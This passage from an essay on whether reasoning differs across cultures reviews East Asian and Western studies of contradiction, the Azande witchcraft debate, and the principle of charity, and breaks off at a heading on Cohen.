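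Nisbett and colleagues speculate that these habits go back to ancient societies. Greek citizens thought of themselves as free individuals and argued in the marketplace and the assembly. On this theory, people who live like that notice separate objects, come to believe that each has fixed properties, and look for rules about kinds of objects. The ancient Chinese saw themselves as parts of a family and a village, where open disagreement could make enemies. They noticed relationships, came to see the world as continuous and always changing, and tried to reconcile opposed claims.

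Mercier finds this history too crude. Nisbett and colleagues link the Chinese concern for harmony to farm work that required cooperation, but Sumerian farmers probably needed even more cooperation to run their irrigation, and Sumer had a rich tradition of debate poems. Nisbett and colleagues accept that medieval Europe's economy resembled ancient China's, but medieval Europe revived logic and formal disputation. In China, Buddhist monks held semi-public disputations from about the fourth to the tenth century. The losers of debates between Buddhists, Daoists and Confucians could lose their temple's property.

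These objections weaken the historical explanation, but today's students could still differ for other reasons.

### What "tolerating contradiction" can mean

Peng and Nisbett (1999), in *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction*, describe a Chinese "principle of contradiction", according to which reality is full of contradictions. They call reasoning that keeps something of both sides "dialectical", though they don't mean the Greek kind of debate. The phrase "tolerating contradiction" could describe at least three kinds of behaviour:

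| What someone does | Example | Does it conflict with logic? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a contradiction | Believes that a shop is open and also that it is not, at the same moment and in the same sense | Yes |
| Compromises between conflicting reports | Hears that ten people came and that twenty came, and guesses fifteen | No |
| Trusts experience over form | Rejects a valid argument because its conclusion is incredible | Only if the question was whether the argument is valid |

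Peng and Nisbett illustrate the Chinese view with the remark that a student is, in many ways, not a student. Aristotle could have agreed, because his law of non-contradiction says only that the same thing can't both have and lack a property at the same time and in the same respect. A graduate student who teaches, for example, can be a student in one classroom and a teacher in the next.

The Chinese word for contradiction, *maodun*, means "spear and shield". It comes from a story, which Mercier retells from a text of the third century BC, about a man who boasts that nothing can pierce his shields and that his halberds can pierce anything. When a listener asks what would happen if he used his halberds on his shields, he has no answer. The joke only works for people who think the two boasts can't both be true.

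### Proverbs, quarrels and falling bodies

Peng and Nisbett began a set of five studies with proverbs that seem to contradict themselves, such as "Too humble is half proud". About 12 percent of the proverbs in a Chinese collection were of this kind, compared with fewer than 3 percent in an American one. Seventy white American students at the University of Michigan preferred American proverbs without a contradiction, while 41 students from Taiwan preferred Chinese proverbs with one. People may just like the proverbs they grew up with, so Peng and Nisbett also tested Yiddish ones. The 32 Chinese graduate students liked the contradictory proverbs more than the 34 Americans did, and the groups did not differ in how much they liked the others.

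Mercier reports that other psychologists had trouble replicating the proverb results, and he thinks a confound produced them. Liking such proverbs is also weak evidence that someone accepts contradictions, because most people take "Too humble is half proud" to mean that a show of humility can be a way of showing off, which is not contradictory.

The same 66 graduate students then explained two everyday conflicts and suggested what to do about them. Peng and Nisbett called an answer dialectical if it considered both sides and looked for a compromise. In the first conflict, grown-up daughters were rejecting their mothers' values, and 72 percent of the Chinese answers were dialectical, compared with 26 percent of the American ones. In the second, college students complained that tests and grades had taken the fun out of learning, and about half the Chinese answers were dialectical, compared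 with 12 percent of the American ones.

These differences are large, but they concern compromise. Two people can both be partly to blame for a quarrel without any contradiction. Mercier adds that Chinese students may have defended the mothers out of respect for family, and the tests because their culture values success at school. With only two conflicts, we can't tell whether the answers reflect attitudes to contradiction or attitudes to mothers and exams.

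The same students also compared pairs of arguments for the same conclusion. One argument was Galileo's refutation of Aristotle's view that heavier bodies fall faster:

1. Suppose that heavier bodies do fall faster.
2. Put a heavy body on top of a light one. Together they weigh more than the heavy body, so they should fall faster than it would alone.
3. But the light body falls more slowly and acts as a brake, so together they should fall more slowly than the heavy body alone.
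4. They can't do both, so the supposition is false.

The holistic argument was that wind and other conditions always affect how things fall, so Aristotle was wrong to consider bodies in isolation. A second pair of arguments was about the existence of God. For each pair, the students chose the more persuasive argument and the more likeable one. Peng and Nisbett found that, out of these four choices, Chinese students chose the holistic argument 2.22 times on average and American students 1.56 times. Random choices would average 2, so neither group had a strong preference. Preferring the argument about wind also didn't require accepting a contradiction. It is a poor argument because it ignores what happens when both bodies fall in the same conditions.

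### When two findings seem to conflict

The fifth study is the most direct. Peng and Nisbett gave 102 students at Michigan and 136 at Beijing University short reports of scientific findings on five topics. One report was that smoking went with being skinny among female college students, and its partner was that heavy doses of nicotine often lead to becoming overweight. Some students read only one report from each pair and others read both. They all rated how strongly they believed each report, from 1 to 9. The two groups agreed about which report in each pair was the more plausible, but they reacted differently to seeing both:

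| Who is rating | Change in belief in the more plausible report | Change in belief in the less plausible report |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who weighs the evidence well | Falls or stays the same | Falls or stays the same |
| American students | Rose | Stayed the same |
| Chinese students | Fell | Rose |

When two reports conflict, evidence for one is no reason to believe the other more. Yet the Americans became more confident of the plausible report after reading evidence against it, and the Chinese became more confident of the implausible one after reading evidence against that. Peng and Nisbett recognise that both groups made a mistake.

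The reports did not contradict one another, so neither mistake amounts to accepting a contradiction. Smokers could be thin on average even if very heavy doses of nicotine make people gain weight. Peng and Nisbett deliberately chose pairs like this to leave room for compromise, so the study can't show whether anyone would accept two statements that can't both be true.

Mercier proposes that interest in the topics explains the result. People tend to examine the arguments when they care about a question, and otherwise go by simple cues such as who is speaking. If a social psychologist and a developmental psychologist disagree, a bored reader may treat them as equally trustworthy and give both the same rating. Mercier and his collaborators had preliminary evidence that, depending on how interesting the topics were, Western participants sometimes answered in the "Chinese" way and Chinese participants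 in the "Western" way.

### Unbelievable conclusions in Seoul and Michigan

Norenzayan, Nisbett and colleagues (2002), in *Cultural Preferences for Formal versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether East Asians trust experience over form. They asked 87 European American students at Michigan and 99 Korean students in Seoul whether the conclusions of various arguments followed from their premises. Some arguments were valid and some were not, and some had believable conclusions and some did not. The instructions told everyone to suppose that the premises were true. The table shows how often each group called the arguments valid, using percentages that Unsworth and Medin (2005), in *Cultural Differences in Belief Bias Associated with Deductive Reasoning?*, later published from the same data:

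| Kind of argument | Koreans | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 87% | 92% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 63% | 77% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 18% | 27% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 10% | 16% |

With valid arguments, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 24 points among Koreans and 15 among Americans. Norenzayan and colleagues concluded that Koreans find it harder, or care less, to separate an argument's form from its content. But with invalid arguments, the effect was slightly smaller for Koreans (8 points) than for Americans (11). The two groups were equally accurate on arguments that used letters or unfamiliar words instead of ordinary ones.

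Unsworth and Medin point out that the Koreans said "valid" less often than the Americans for every kind of argument, valid or not. They therefore compared overall accuracy and found no significant difference between the groups, even when the conclusions were unbelievable (77 percent for the Koreans and 80 percent for the Americans). They conclude that there is no evidence of a stronger belief bias in Koreans.

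Accuracy is a poor measure of belief bias, though. Someone who accepts believable conclusions a little more readily will be right more often about valid arguments and wrong more often about invalid ones, and the two effects can cancel out. A better measure is the average effect of believability over both kinds of argument, which is about 16 points for the Koreans and 13 for the Americans. The difference may be real, but it is small compared with the gap Scribner found between Kpelle villagers and students.

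Norenzayan and colleagues found a clearer difference when no answer was wrong. They showed students two groups of drawings, such as flowers, and a new drawing that shared one feature with every member of one group but looked more like the other group overall. When asked which group the new drawing belonged to, most students of every cultural background went by the single feature. When asked which group it was most similar to, European Americans still went by the single feature 69 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for Asian Americans and 41 percent for East Asians. The Asian Americans had grown up in the United States, so the result suggests people learn this preference from their surroundings.

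Another experiment used arguments such as "All birds have ulnar arteries, therefore all penguins have ulnar arteries". Koreans found this less convincing than the same argument about eagles, which are more typical birds. Americans found both equally convincing at first, but after seeing typical and atypical examples, they also found the penguin argument less convincing. Mercier cites this as proof that a small nudge can remove the cultural difference. He is right, although the nudge made the Americans less logical rather than making the Koreans more logical.

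### Later tests

Mercier, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?*, tested other explanations for two of Peng and Nisbett's experiments and added a new experiment. Their Chinese and French participants behaved similarly, without the differences that Peng and Nisbett had reported. This is strong evidence against a general contrast between East and West. It is less decisive about Americans, who may be unusual among Westerners in becoming more confident when they read contrary evidence.

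An earlier study, *Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context*, looked at how people respond when someone contradicts their opinion. Japanese and French participants both gave more weight to their own view. So East Asians don't always look for a middle way, and may be less inclined to when the disagreement involves them.

*Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010), a review of a decade of research, reports that many studies have replicated Peng and Nisbett's core finding, which it describes as a difference in how far people see the world as contradictory and always changing. Someone who believes the world is full of contradictions may still weigh two conflicting reports as anyone else would.

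A 2015 study by Zhang, Galbraith and colleagues compared Japanese, Chinese and British students. According to a summary by Pfeifer and Yama (2017), in *Counterfactuals, indicative conditionals, and negation under uncertainty*, East Asians were no more dialectical than Westerners when they met contradictory opinions, but they were more likely to think dialectical thinking wise. If so, a cultural difference will appear in studies of what people say they admire but may not appear in studies of how they judge evidence.

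Other parts of the holistic thesis may be more secure. In *Western researchers can and should be accessing Eastern samples*, Wang (2023) reports a replication, with 3,535 participants, of earlier cross-cultural work on whether people group things by relationship or by category. Luria's peasant who kept the log with the saw was grouping by relationship. But a person can group things this way and still reject contradictions, as Luria's villagers did.

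### "If" in Osaka

Conditionals are a good place to look for different rules of inference, because so much reasoning depends on "if". Pfeifer and Yama gave 63 students in Osaka a story about Hanako, who checks toy blocks in a factory. The students judged whether Hanako could tell how sure to be of various conclusions. Pfeifer and Yama compared the answers with those of Western participants in earlier studies, since they did not test a Western group themselves. The table shows how many people gave the answer that Pfeifer and Yama's theory predicts:

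| Statement or argument | Predicted answer | Japanese students | Earlier Western samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is not the case that, if the block is a cube, it is not a cube. | Holds | 76% | 75% |
| Every S is P. So if something is S, it is P. | Holds | 89% | 73% |
| The block is a cube. If it is a cube, it is red. So it is red. | Holds | 54% | 68% |
| The block is not a cube. So if it is a cube, it is red. | Can't tell | 83% | 87% |

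The predictions assume that people judge "if it is a cube, it is red" by thinking only about cubes and how likely they are to be red. In textbook logic, the bottom argument is valid because an "if" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, but hardly anyone in Japan or the West reasons that way.

The top row comes closest to testing an open contradiction, and its two figures are almost identical. In the third row, 43 percent of the Japanese students said that Hanako couldn't tell. The premises said only that she was "quite sure" of each statement, so some students may have been cautious about combining uncertain statements. Pfeifer and Yama conclude that their data are evidence against cultural differences in reasoning about conditionals. However, the groups weren't tested side by side, and a sample of 63 could easily miss a modest difference.

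### Eyewitnesses and hearsay in Turkish and English

In everyday life, people mostly argue about what is likely, and their conclusions depend on whom they trust. Karaslaan, Hohenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Informal Argumentation*, compared Turkish and English participants because the two languages differ in how speakers express evidence. A Turkish speaker who says there was a storm must choose a verb ending that shows whether she saw it, inferred it or heard about it, while an English speaker can leave this out.

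Karaslaan and colleagues varied both the kind of evidence and the reliability of the informant in short dialogues, and the two cultures responded differently to both. They then asked whether the participants were following different rules or feeding different assumptions into the same rule. The rule they had in mind was Bayes' theorem, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose that a reliable informant would report a storm 90 percent of the time if there was one and 10 percent of the time if there wasn't, while an unreliable informant might as well toss a coin. Two listeners who start out undecided could then reach different conclusions:

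| Step | Trusting listener | Wary listener |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the informant is reliable | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance of this report if there was a storm | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.82 | 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.66 |
| Chance of this report if there was no storm | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.34 |
| Belief in the storm after the report | 82% | 66% |

Both listeners use the same rule and disagree only about the informant. Karaslaan and colleagues found that a model of this kind fitted both cultures well, as long as its inputs could differ between them. This shows that people can reach different conclusions using the same rule, but it doesn't prove that the two cultures do, because a model with adjustable inputs can sometimes fit people who reason in another way.

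Such differences also appear between nearby countries. Karaslaan and colleagues cite research in which French participants paid less attention than Dutch participants to whether an expert knew the relevant subject. A gap between Michigan and Beijing may therefore be one of many national differences rather than a division between Western and East Asian traditions.

### Different rules, or different choices?

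If East Asians and Westerners had different rules of inference, the difference should appear even when experience doesn't conflict with an argument's logical form. Norenzayan and colleagues found no such difference when they used letters and unfamiliar words. Young children also seem to recognise the same basic faults in an argument. In *Japanese preschoolers' evaluation of circular and non-circular arguments* (Mercier, Sudo and colleagues, 2017), two characters disagreed about which way a dog had gone. One said she had seen it go that way, and the other said it had gone that way because it went in that direction. Of 41 five-year-olds in Tokyo, 32 believed the eyewitness. An earlier version with 28 children gave a weaker result, perhaps because the experimenter asked the same question three times. In earlier studies, Swiss and Maya children had also preferred the non-circular argument.

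The evidence fits better with a difference in what people regard as a good reason. Mercier describes an experiment by Briley, Morris and Simonson in which people chose one of three products. Two were very good in one respect and poor in another, and the third was a compromise. Americans and people from Hong Kong chose alike unless they were asked to give reasons. When they were asked, the Americans chose the extreme products more often, and the Hong Kong participants chose the compromise more often. The Hong Kong participants' preference for compromise appeared when they had to defend their choice, so it did not come from thinking less. Presumably they expected others to find moderation easy to defend.

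People can also change their approach quickly. In a study by Louis Lee and Philip Johnson-Laird, Chinese and American participants were equally likely to solve a problem by deduction, and both groups used deduction much more often if they had just solved unrelated deductive problems. East Asians and Westerners probably share the basic rules of inference and differ modestly in when they apply them and how much they admire people who do.

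## Could a whole culture follow a different logic?

The students in Seoul and Michigan had all spent years in modern schools, so they might share rules of inference because their schools taught similar things. It would be better to look for another logic among a people with few schools and very different beliefs. Philosophers have argued most about the Azande, who live where South Sudan, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard spent twenty months with them between 1926 and 1930. Their beliefs about witchcraft seemed to him to conflict with one another, and the Azande seemed untroubled by this.

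### One witch in the clan

The Azande told Evans-Pritchard that witchcraft was a physical substance in a witch's belly. Sons inherited it from their fathers and daughters from their mothers. In the past, people had sometimes opened a corpse to look for it. A Zande clan is a group of people who trace their descent through men, so it seemed to Evans-Pritchard that one proven witch should make every man in his clan a witch:

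1. A man is a witch if and only if he has witchcraft substance.
2. If a man has the substance, all his sons have it.
3. A man can get the substance only from his father.
4. All the men of a clan descend from one ancestor through the male line.
5. This man belongs to the clan, and he is a witch.
6. So every man in the clan is a witch.

If this man has the substance, so did his father and grandfather, all the way back to the clan's founder. The founder passed it to all his sons, who passed it to theirs, so every living man of the clan has it. If Wx means "x has the substance" and f(x) is the father of x, the rules of inheritance amount to Wx ↔ Wf(x), so either every man in a male line has the substance or none does.

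*Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (French, 2011) reprints a version of the argument that leaves out the premise that a man can get the substance only from his father. Without that premise, the argument isn't valid, because the witch might be the first in his family. His sons would then be witches, but his brothers and cousins might not be.

According to Evans-Pritchard, the Azande saw the sense of the argument but did not accept its conclusion. In practice they suspected only a witch's close relatives on his father's side. By the same rules of inheritance, an autopsy that found no witchcraft substance should have cleared the whole clan, but they did not treat it that way either.

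People who reject the conclusion of a valid argument contradict themselves only if they still accept all its premises. The dispute is about whether the Azande did this, and whether it would matter if they had.

### Not interested, or not that kind of belief?

Evans-Pritchard's own explanation was that the Azande had "no theoretical interest in the subject" and that nothing in their lives forced them to face it. They dealt with witchcraft by consulting oracles. The most trusted method was to give poison to a chicken, put a question to the poison, and see whether the bird died. Evans-Pritchard (1935), in *Witchcraft*, reports that nobody asked an oracle whether a neighbour was a witch. A sick man asked whether a particular neighbour, usually one he had quarrelled with, was making him ill at that moment. If the answer was no, he did not know whether the neighbour was a witch and did not care.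 So nobody had reason to list the witches and compare the list with the clans.

A second conflict in Zande beliefs supports this explanation. The Azande blamed practically every death on a witch, and the dead person's family had to avenge it by magic:

1. A man dies, and his family makes magic to kill the unknown witch who killed him.
2. A neighbour dies, and the oracles confirm that he was the witch.
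3. The neighbour's family believes that a witch killed him, and makes magic in turn.

So the neighbour's death was a just punishment to one family and a murder to the other. Most people never noticed the contradiction because the families kept the names secret, and a family that knew of the other's revenge assumed it was a pretence. But the princes knew all the names, because their own oracles had to confirm each act of vengeance. When Evans-Pritchard asked Prince Gangura how he could accept both accounts of one death, Gangura smiled and admitted that all was not well with the system. Gangura knew both accounts and recognised the problem, as we would expect if he shared Evans-Pritchard's logic and most of his subjects merely lacked the information.

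The philosopher Peter Winch thought that Evans-Pritchard had asked the wrong question. *Synopsis of Winch* reports his view that the Azande do not use their ideas about witchcraft as a theory for gaining a "quasi-scientific understanding of the world". He therefore thought that a European who presses those ideas until they yield a contradiction has misunderstood them. Dennis and Rooke, in *Zande magic and the Dawkins delusion*, defend Winch's wider claim that what counts as logical depends on the practice. For instance, it is illogical in Christianity to think of pitting one's strength against God's, and in science to ignore a properly conducted experiment.

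Winch is right that a belief can have a use that doesn't depend on working out all its consequences. Calculating how fast Santa's sleigh would have to travel doesn't refute the custom of leaving out a stocking at Christmas. But his two examples only weakly support the idea that there are different standards of logic. Someone who believes that God is all-powerful and still hopes to overpower him is inconsistent by ordinary standards. The Christian and the scientist start from different premises, but the same rule determines whether each has contradicted their own.

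The Azande also gave reasons for their beliefs about witchcraft, as people do for other beliefs. Evans-Pritchard tells of a boy who knocked his foot against a stump and blamed witchcraft when the cut festered. Evans-Pritchard objected that the stump had grown there naturally and that the boy had been careless. The boy agreed about the stump, but said he had been looking out for stumps, as every Zande does, and would have seen this one if nobody had bewitched him. He added that most cuts heal quickly and this one had not. His premise about witchcraft was false, but he gave evidence for his view of what had caused the injury.

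### A logic of their own?

The sociologist David Bloor drew a bolder conclusion from the Azande in *Knowledge and Social Imagery*. The philosopher Timm Triplett, in *Azande Logic Versus Western Logic?* (1988), summarises Bloor as suggesting a form of logical relativism, in which there are incompatible ways of reasoning logically and no rules independent of culture could decide between them. With his colleague Barry Barnes, Bloor also described logic as "a learned body of scholarly lore" full of conventions and expedient restrictions. That fairly describes logic textbooks, which have a particular history, but it doesn't follow that the inferences they describe are conventions too.

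Jennings (1989) defends Bloor in *Zande Logic and Western Logic*. He describes logic as the shared patterns of thought that a society selects from those people are naturally inclined to follow. On this view, outsiders find a contradiction among the Azande only because they apply Western logic to Zande beliefs. Jennings thinks that contradictions are unacceptable because of the practical trouble they cause. If someone tells you that it is raining and not raining, you can't act on both claims, because you can't both take your umbrella and leave it behind. Nothing a Zande had to do depended on whether a distant clansman was a witch, so the Azande never had that kind of trouble.

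A different logic should have at least one different rule, and it is hard to find one among the Azande. They suspected a witch's close relatives because they thought witchcraft ran in families. So they accepted the step from "the substance passes from father to son" and "this man has the substance" to "his son has it". If they refused the same step for a distant relative, they must have doubted something about the relative or the substance, because the form of the step was the same.

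David Cooper made the most definite proposal in 1975, suggesting that Zande thought about witchcraft follows a logic devised by Jan Łukasiewicz, in which a statement can be true, false or indeterminate. If the Azande treat the premise about inheritance as indeterminate, because they think nobody could test it, they needn't accept the conclusion.

Merrilee Salmon objected in 1978 that this logic doesn't fit what the Azande believed. It gives these values to a statement, its denial and the two together:

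| p | not p | p and not p |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | False |
| Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| False | True | False |

Under Cooper's proposal, a contradiction avoids being false only when both of its halves are indeterminate. To treat "All Azande are witches and not all Azande are witches" as indeterminate, the Azande would therefore have to treat "Not all Azande are witches" as indeterminate. But they thought it was true, because autopsies had cleared some people. The proposal is also unnecessary, since people using ordinary logic can decline to draw a conclusion from a premise they are unsure of.

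### Rejecting a premise

Salmon and Triplett both argued that the Azande reasoned in the ordinary way. If premises lead to a conclusion that you are sure is false, at least one premise must be false. Logicians call this *reductio ad absurdum*, and Socrates relied on it when he showed people that their opinions conflicted. When someone pointed out that a witch's whole clan should be witches, the Azande had several replies, and each of them denies a premise:

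| What the Azande replied | Premise that it denies |
|---|---|
| The witch was a bastard, so he was not one of us. | The witch belongs to the clan. |
| Some men have the substance, but it stays "cool" and never acts. | Every man with the substance is a witch. |
| Only very close relatives of a witch inherit it. | A witch's sons all have the substance, however long the line. |

The reply about bastards is the best evidence that the Azande reasoned normally, because it follows validly from premises they believed, including the rule of inheritance. The accused man's family reasoned that men inherit witchcraft only from their fathers, that there was none in their line, and that this man had it, so his father must have been someone else. Evans-Pritchard heard that relatives sometimes beat the witch's mother to make her name her lover.

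Jennings replied that these were the reactions of individuals and not part of established Zande thought. On that view, the Azande would reason by ordinary logic as individuals and by another logic as a society, which French finds implausible. It is also unclear who would do the second kind of reasoning.

The poison oracle shows how the Azande treated a contradiction when something depended on it. They tested each answer on two birds, and if both died or both survived, they threw out the verdict as contradictory. People whose logic allowed contradictions would not have needed this check. But the Azande did not conclude that the oracle was unreliable. They could always explain a particular failure, and they seldom compared one consultation with another.

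French concludes that the Azande held their beliefs about witchcraft more loosely than their beliefs about chickens. The Azande admitted that they did not know how witchcraft killed people, and suggested asking an older man or a witch-doctor. French compares them to people who use electricity without understanding it and would refer a questioner to a physicist. He points out that physicists have also worked with theories they knew to be inconsistent, such as Niels Bohr's model of the atom. If he is right, the same description fits much of Western science, and there is no separate Zande logic to explain.

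In *Zande Sorites* (2014), the philosopher Roy Sorensen thinks that the Azande were irrational, but only in a way that everyone is. A sorites is a puzzle about small steps. Taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, yet if we repeat the step often enough, we must conclude that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, it seems safe to infer that a witch's son is a witch, but repeating the inference often enough makes the whole clan witches. Most people leave the heap puzzle unsolved and go on talking about heaps. Sorensen's comparison explains why the Azande suspected close relatives and not distant ones. His claim that they did not try to defend their beliefs is harder to accept, since the replies in the table are defences.

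Triplett is more convincing than Bloor and Jennings. In *Is There Anthropological Evidence that Logic Is Culturally Relative?* (1994), he concludes that the Azande "reason just as we do". That may be a little too strong, since Evans-Pritchard found that they rarely raised the question unless he did. But people everywhere often fail to follow up the consequences of their beliefs. Widlok and Stenning (2018), in *Seeking Common Cause between Cognitive Science and Ethnography*, report that anthropologists have come to doubt explanations that assign one logic to "us" and another to "them".

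Nobody can now settle the remaining doubts by asking the Azande. Braak (2024) reports in *Witchcraft, disputes, and trials among the Azande (2014–2016)* that inherited witchcraft has disappeared among the Azande of South Sudan, although other kinds of harmful magic remain. He never came across an accusation of inherited witchcraft in his interviews since 2015. Philosophers are therefore still interpreting one observer's account of conversations from the 1920s.

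### Can a translator find an illogical people?

Some philosophers think that this search could never have succeeded, because nobody could recognise a thoroughly illogical people. Evans-Pritchard reported what the Azande said in English, so he first had to decide which of their words meant "all", "not" and "witch". The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that a translator can't find the words for "not" and "and" without also finding that the speakers obey some laws of logic. His argument, as Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, present it, goes roughly like this:

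1. A translator can tell which words mean "not" and "and" only from which sentences the speakers accept and reject.
2. A word means "not" only if adding it to a short sentence that people accept gives one that they reject, and the reverse.
3. A word means "and" only if people accept the joined sentence when they accept both parts, and otherwise do not.
4. Nobody accepts and rejects the same sentence at the same time.
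5. People who accepted "p and not p" would have to accept p, because of what "and" means. They would also have to accept "not p" and therefore reject p, because of what "not" means.
6. So if people seem to accept "p and not p", the translator has misunderstood one of the words.

We reason like this in our own language. When you ask a friend whether she enjoyed a party and she answers "yes and no", you assume that she enjoyed some of it, not that she believes a contradiction. The argument depends mostly on the premise that nobody accepts and rejects the same sentence at once. That premise is plausible if accepting and rejecting are things people do, such as nodding or shaking their heads. It is much like Jennings's point about the umbrella, although he used that point to defend a separate Zande logic.

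Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, extended the idea from a few small words to everything a person says. His rule, the principle of charity, is that an interpreter must take speakers to be mostly consistent and mostly right. The name comes from Neil Wilson, who used it in 1959, according to *Rationality in Linguistic Interpretation*. Davidson's argument can be set out as follows:

1. To understand strangers, an interpreter has to work out both what their sentences mean and what they believe.
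2. The evidence is which sentences they hold true, and in what circumstances. This depends on both at once, because people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe.
3. The interpreter can separate the two only by assuming that the strangers are mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards.
4. So any interpretation that succeeds will find them mostly right and mostly consistent.
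5. If no interpretation could succeed, there would be no reason to think that they were speaking or had beliefs at all.
6. So nobody could find a people who had beliefs and were mostly illogical.

Suppose strangers say a certain word whenever a goat walks past. We would naturally conclude that the word means "goat". But if they might be wrong about nearly everything, it could just as well mean "leopard", and they could be mistaking every goat for one. We could then never learn what any of their words meant by observing them.

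### Intelligible mistakes

Both arguments allow for some error. The question is how much, and Thagard and Nisbett, a philosopher and the psychologist whose later work compared East Asians with Westerners, point out that "charity" can mean anything from ordinary caution to a ban. They list five versions, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Do not assume beforehand that people are irrational.
2. Do not give the view that they are irrational any special favour beforehand.
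3. Do not call them irrational without a well-supported account of what they are doing instead.
4. Call them irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never call them irrational.

Thagard and Nisbett defend the version that asks for a well-supported account. Quine's argument seems to lead to "never", and they think it goes wrong when a translation is already well established. Suppose that a word behaves like "not" in thousands of ordinary conversations, and then the speakers accept both a sentence and its denial in a ritual. Quine would revise the translation, but they think it at least as reasonable to conclude that the speakers are inconsistent about that one subject. They add that one contradiction needn't affect everything else a person believes, although in textbook logic any statement follows from a contradiction:

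1. It is raining and it is not raining.
2. So it is raining.
3. So it is raining or cotton grows in England.
4. But it is not raining.
5. So cotton grows in England.

Each step is valid by textbook rules, but nobody reasons from a contradiction in this way. As Thagard and Nisbett note, logic permits inferences but doesn't require people to make them. Some modern systems, called paraconsistent logics, change the rules so that a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement.

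Their examples of real contradictions vary in quality. They cite the Nuer of South Sudan, who say that a light over a swamp is spirit but deny that spirit is the light. That would be illogical if "is" meant "is the same thing as", but the Nuer may just have been classifying the light, as we do when we say that a whale is a mammal without meaning that mammals are whales. They also cite Berbers in Morocco, who believe that God chooses certain holy men, when in fact the holy men's neighbours choose them by using their services. This false belief helps the institution to work, but holding it doesn't require believing a contradiction.

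Hegel is a better example, because we know his language well and he meant what he wrote. He claimed that a moving thing is "here and not here" at the same moment. Thagard and Nisbett think the only reasonable way to translate this is as a challenge to the law of non-contradiction. But readers can tell that Hegel was defying the law only because he used "and" and "not" normally elsewhere. His case refutes a rule against ever interpreting someone as contradicting himself, but not Davidson's claim that we must interpret people as mostly consistent.

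A more serious objection is to Davidson's claim that an interpreter has to assume strangers are mostly right and consistent. The philosopher Stephen Stich, whom Thagard and Nisbett quote, thinks it is enough to assume they are similar to us. We can attribute false beliefs and bad inferences to people as long as these are "errors that we can imagine ourselves making". For example, most students who do Peter Wason's card task choose the wrong cards, but we can easily understand what they were thinking. Richard Grandy made a related proposal, which he called the principle of humanity.

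If Stich is right, people can be intelligible to us without always being logical, and they may share large, systematic errors. This weakens Davidson's conclusion but doesn't overturn it entirely. We could not imagine ourselves making the errors of a person who kept no belief from one sentence to the next and never gave up a claim when something ruled it out, so we could not say what that person believed. Even the weaker principle therefore requires a good deal of simple inference.

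French favours an account by David Henderson that divides translation into two stages. At first, translators must be charitable, because they are still learning the words for chickens, sons and rain and have nothing else to go on. Once they can follow ordinary conversation, they should look for the interpretation that best explains what people say, even if it makes some of the speakers' beliefs inconsistent. Evans-Pritchard needed charity to learn how the Azande talk about fathers and sons. He could then find a conflict in what they said about witches and explain it by the questions they asked their oracles.

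### What charity leaves open

A strict principle of charity would make the search for an illogical people pointless, because translators could never report that a people accepts contradictions. Every people would appear logical, so the translators' reports couldn't be evidence that people everywhere are logical. Cole and Scribner found no "primitive" logic in the studies they reviewed, but that finding is evidence only because researchers could have reported one. The version of charity that Thagard and Nisbett defend would have allowed such a report if the researchers also had evidence of what people were doing instead.

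Charity also allows some real differences in logic. Quine's tests for "and" and "not" concern simple sentences that people are ready to accept or reject, so they don't settle what to do with a sentence that nobody can yet prove or disprove. Most mathematicians accept "either this is true or it is not" about any such sentence. Intuitionists, who follow a stricter logic, accept it only when there is a way to show which. The two groups can read each other's papers and agree about nearly all everyday inferences. A whole people could differ from its neighbours in the same way and still be intelligible, although the reports about the Azande give no evidence of such a difference.

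The arguments for charity do not establish how often people reason from stated premises. Quine's argument requires only that people do not accept and reject the same sentence at once. Davidson's requires that their beliefs be mostly coherent. Someone can meet both conditions without ever treating a stranger's sentence as a premise. A 37-year-old villager in Luria's study said that cotton would not grow in England if it was cold there, and then refused to say whether it was cold. The interviewers could translate his refusal only because he used "if" and "not" as they did.

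## Can a standard of good reasoning be derived from how people have learned to reason?

The 37-year-old villager and the young Uzbek who told him that the bears must be white were both consistent enough for a translator to understand. To decide which of them reasoned better, we need a stricter standard than the principle of charity. Many philosophers have looked for one in the inferences people accept after thinking about them, but people may accept an inference only because someone taught them to.

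### Goodman's circle

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed a standard of this kind in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). He wanted to answer a question that David Hume had raised in the eighteenth century. Bread has always nourished us, and we expect it to nourish us tomorrow, but what justifies this expectation? Goodman suggested that we first look at how we justify deductions, and then treat predictions in the same way:

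1. We justify a particular inference by showing that it follows a valid general rule.
2. We justify a general rule by showing that it agrees with the particular inferences we make and accept.
3. If a rule leads to an inference that we are unwilling to accept, we change the rule. If an inference breaks a rule that we are unwilling to change, we reject the inference.
4. When the rules and the inferences agree, both are justified, and no further justification is needed.

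Someone who accepts the rule "If most A are B, and most B are C, then most A are C" may give it up after applying it to Rhode Island. Most Rhode Islanders are Americans, and most Americans live outside Rhode Island, but it doesn't follow that most Rhode Islanders live outside Rhode Island. In other cases, people give up an inference because it conflicts with a rule they accept. After a coin has landed heads five times, many people feel that tails is due, but they may change their minds when they remember that one toss can't affect the next.

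Goodman admitted that his account looks circular but called the circle "a virtuous one". John Rawls, who used a similar method in ethics, gave the resulting agreement its usual name, reflective equilibrium. On Goodman's account, our expectation about bread is justified because it follows rules that agree with the predictions we accept on reflection. Goodman did not say what to do when a rule conflicts with an inference and we are equally unwilling to give up either.

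### Cohen's defence of ordinary people

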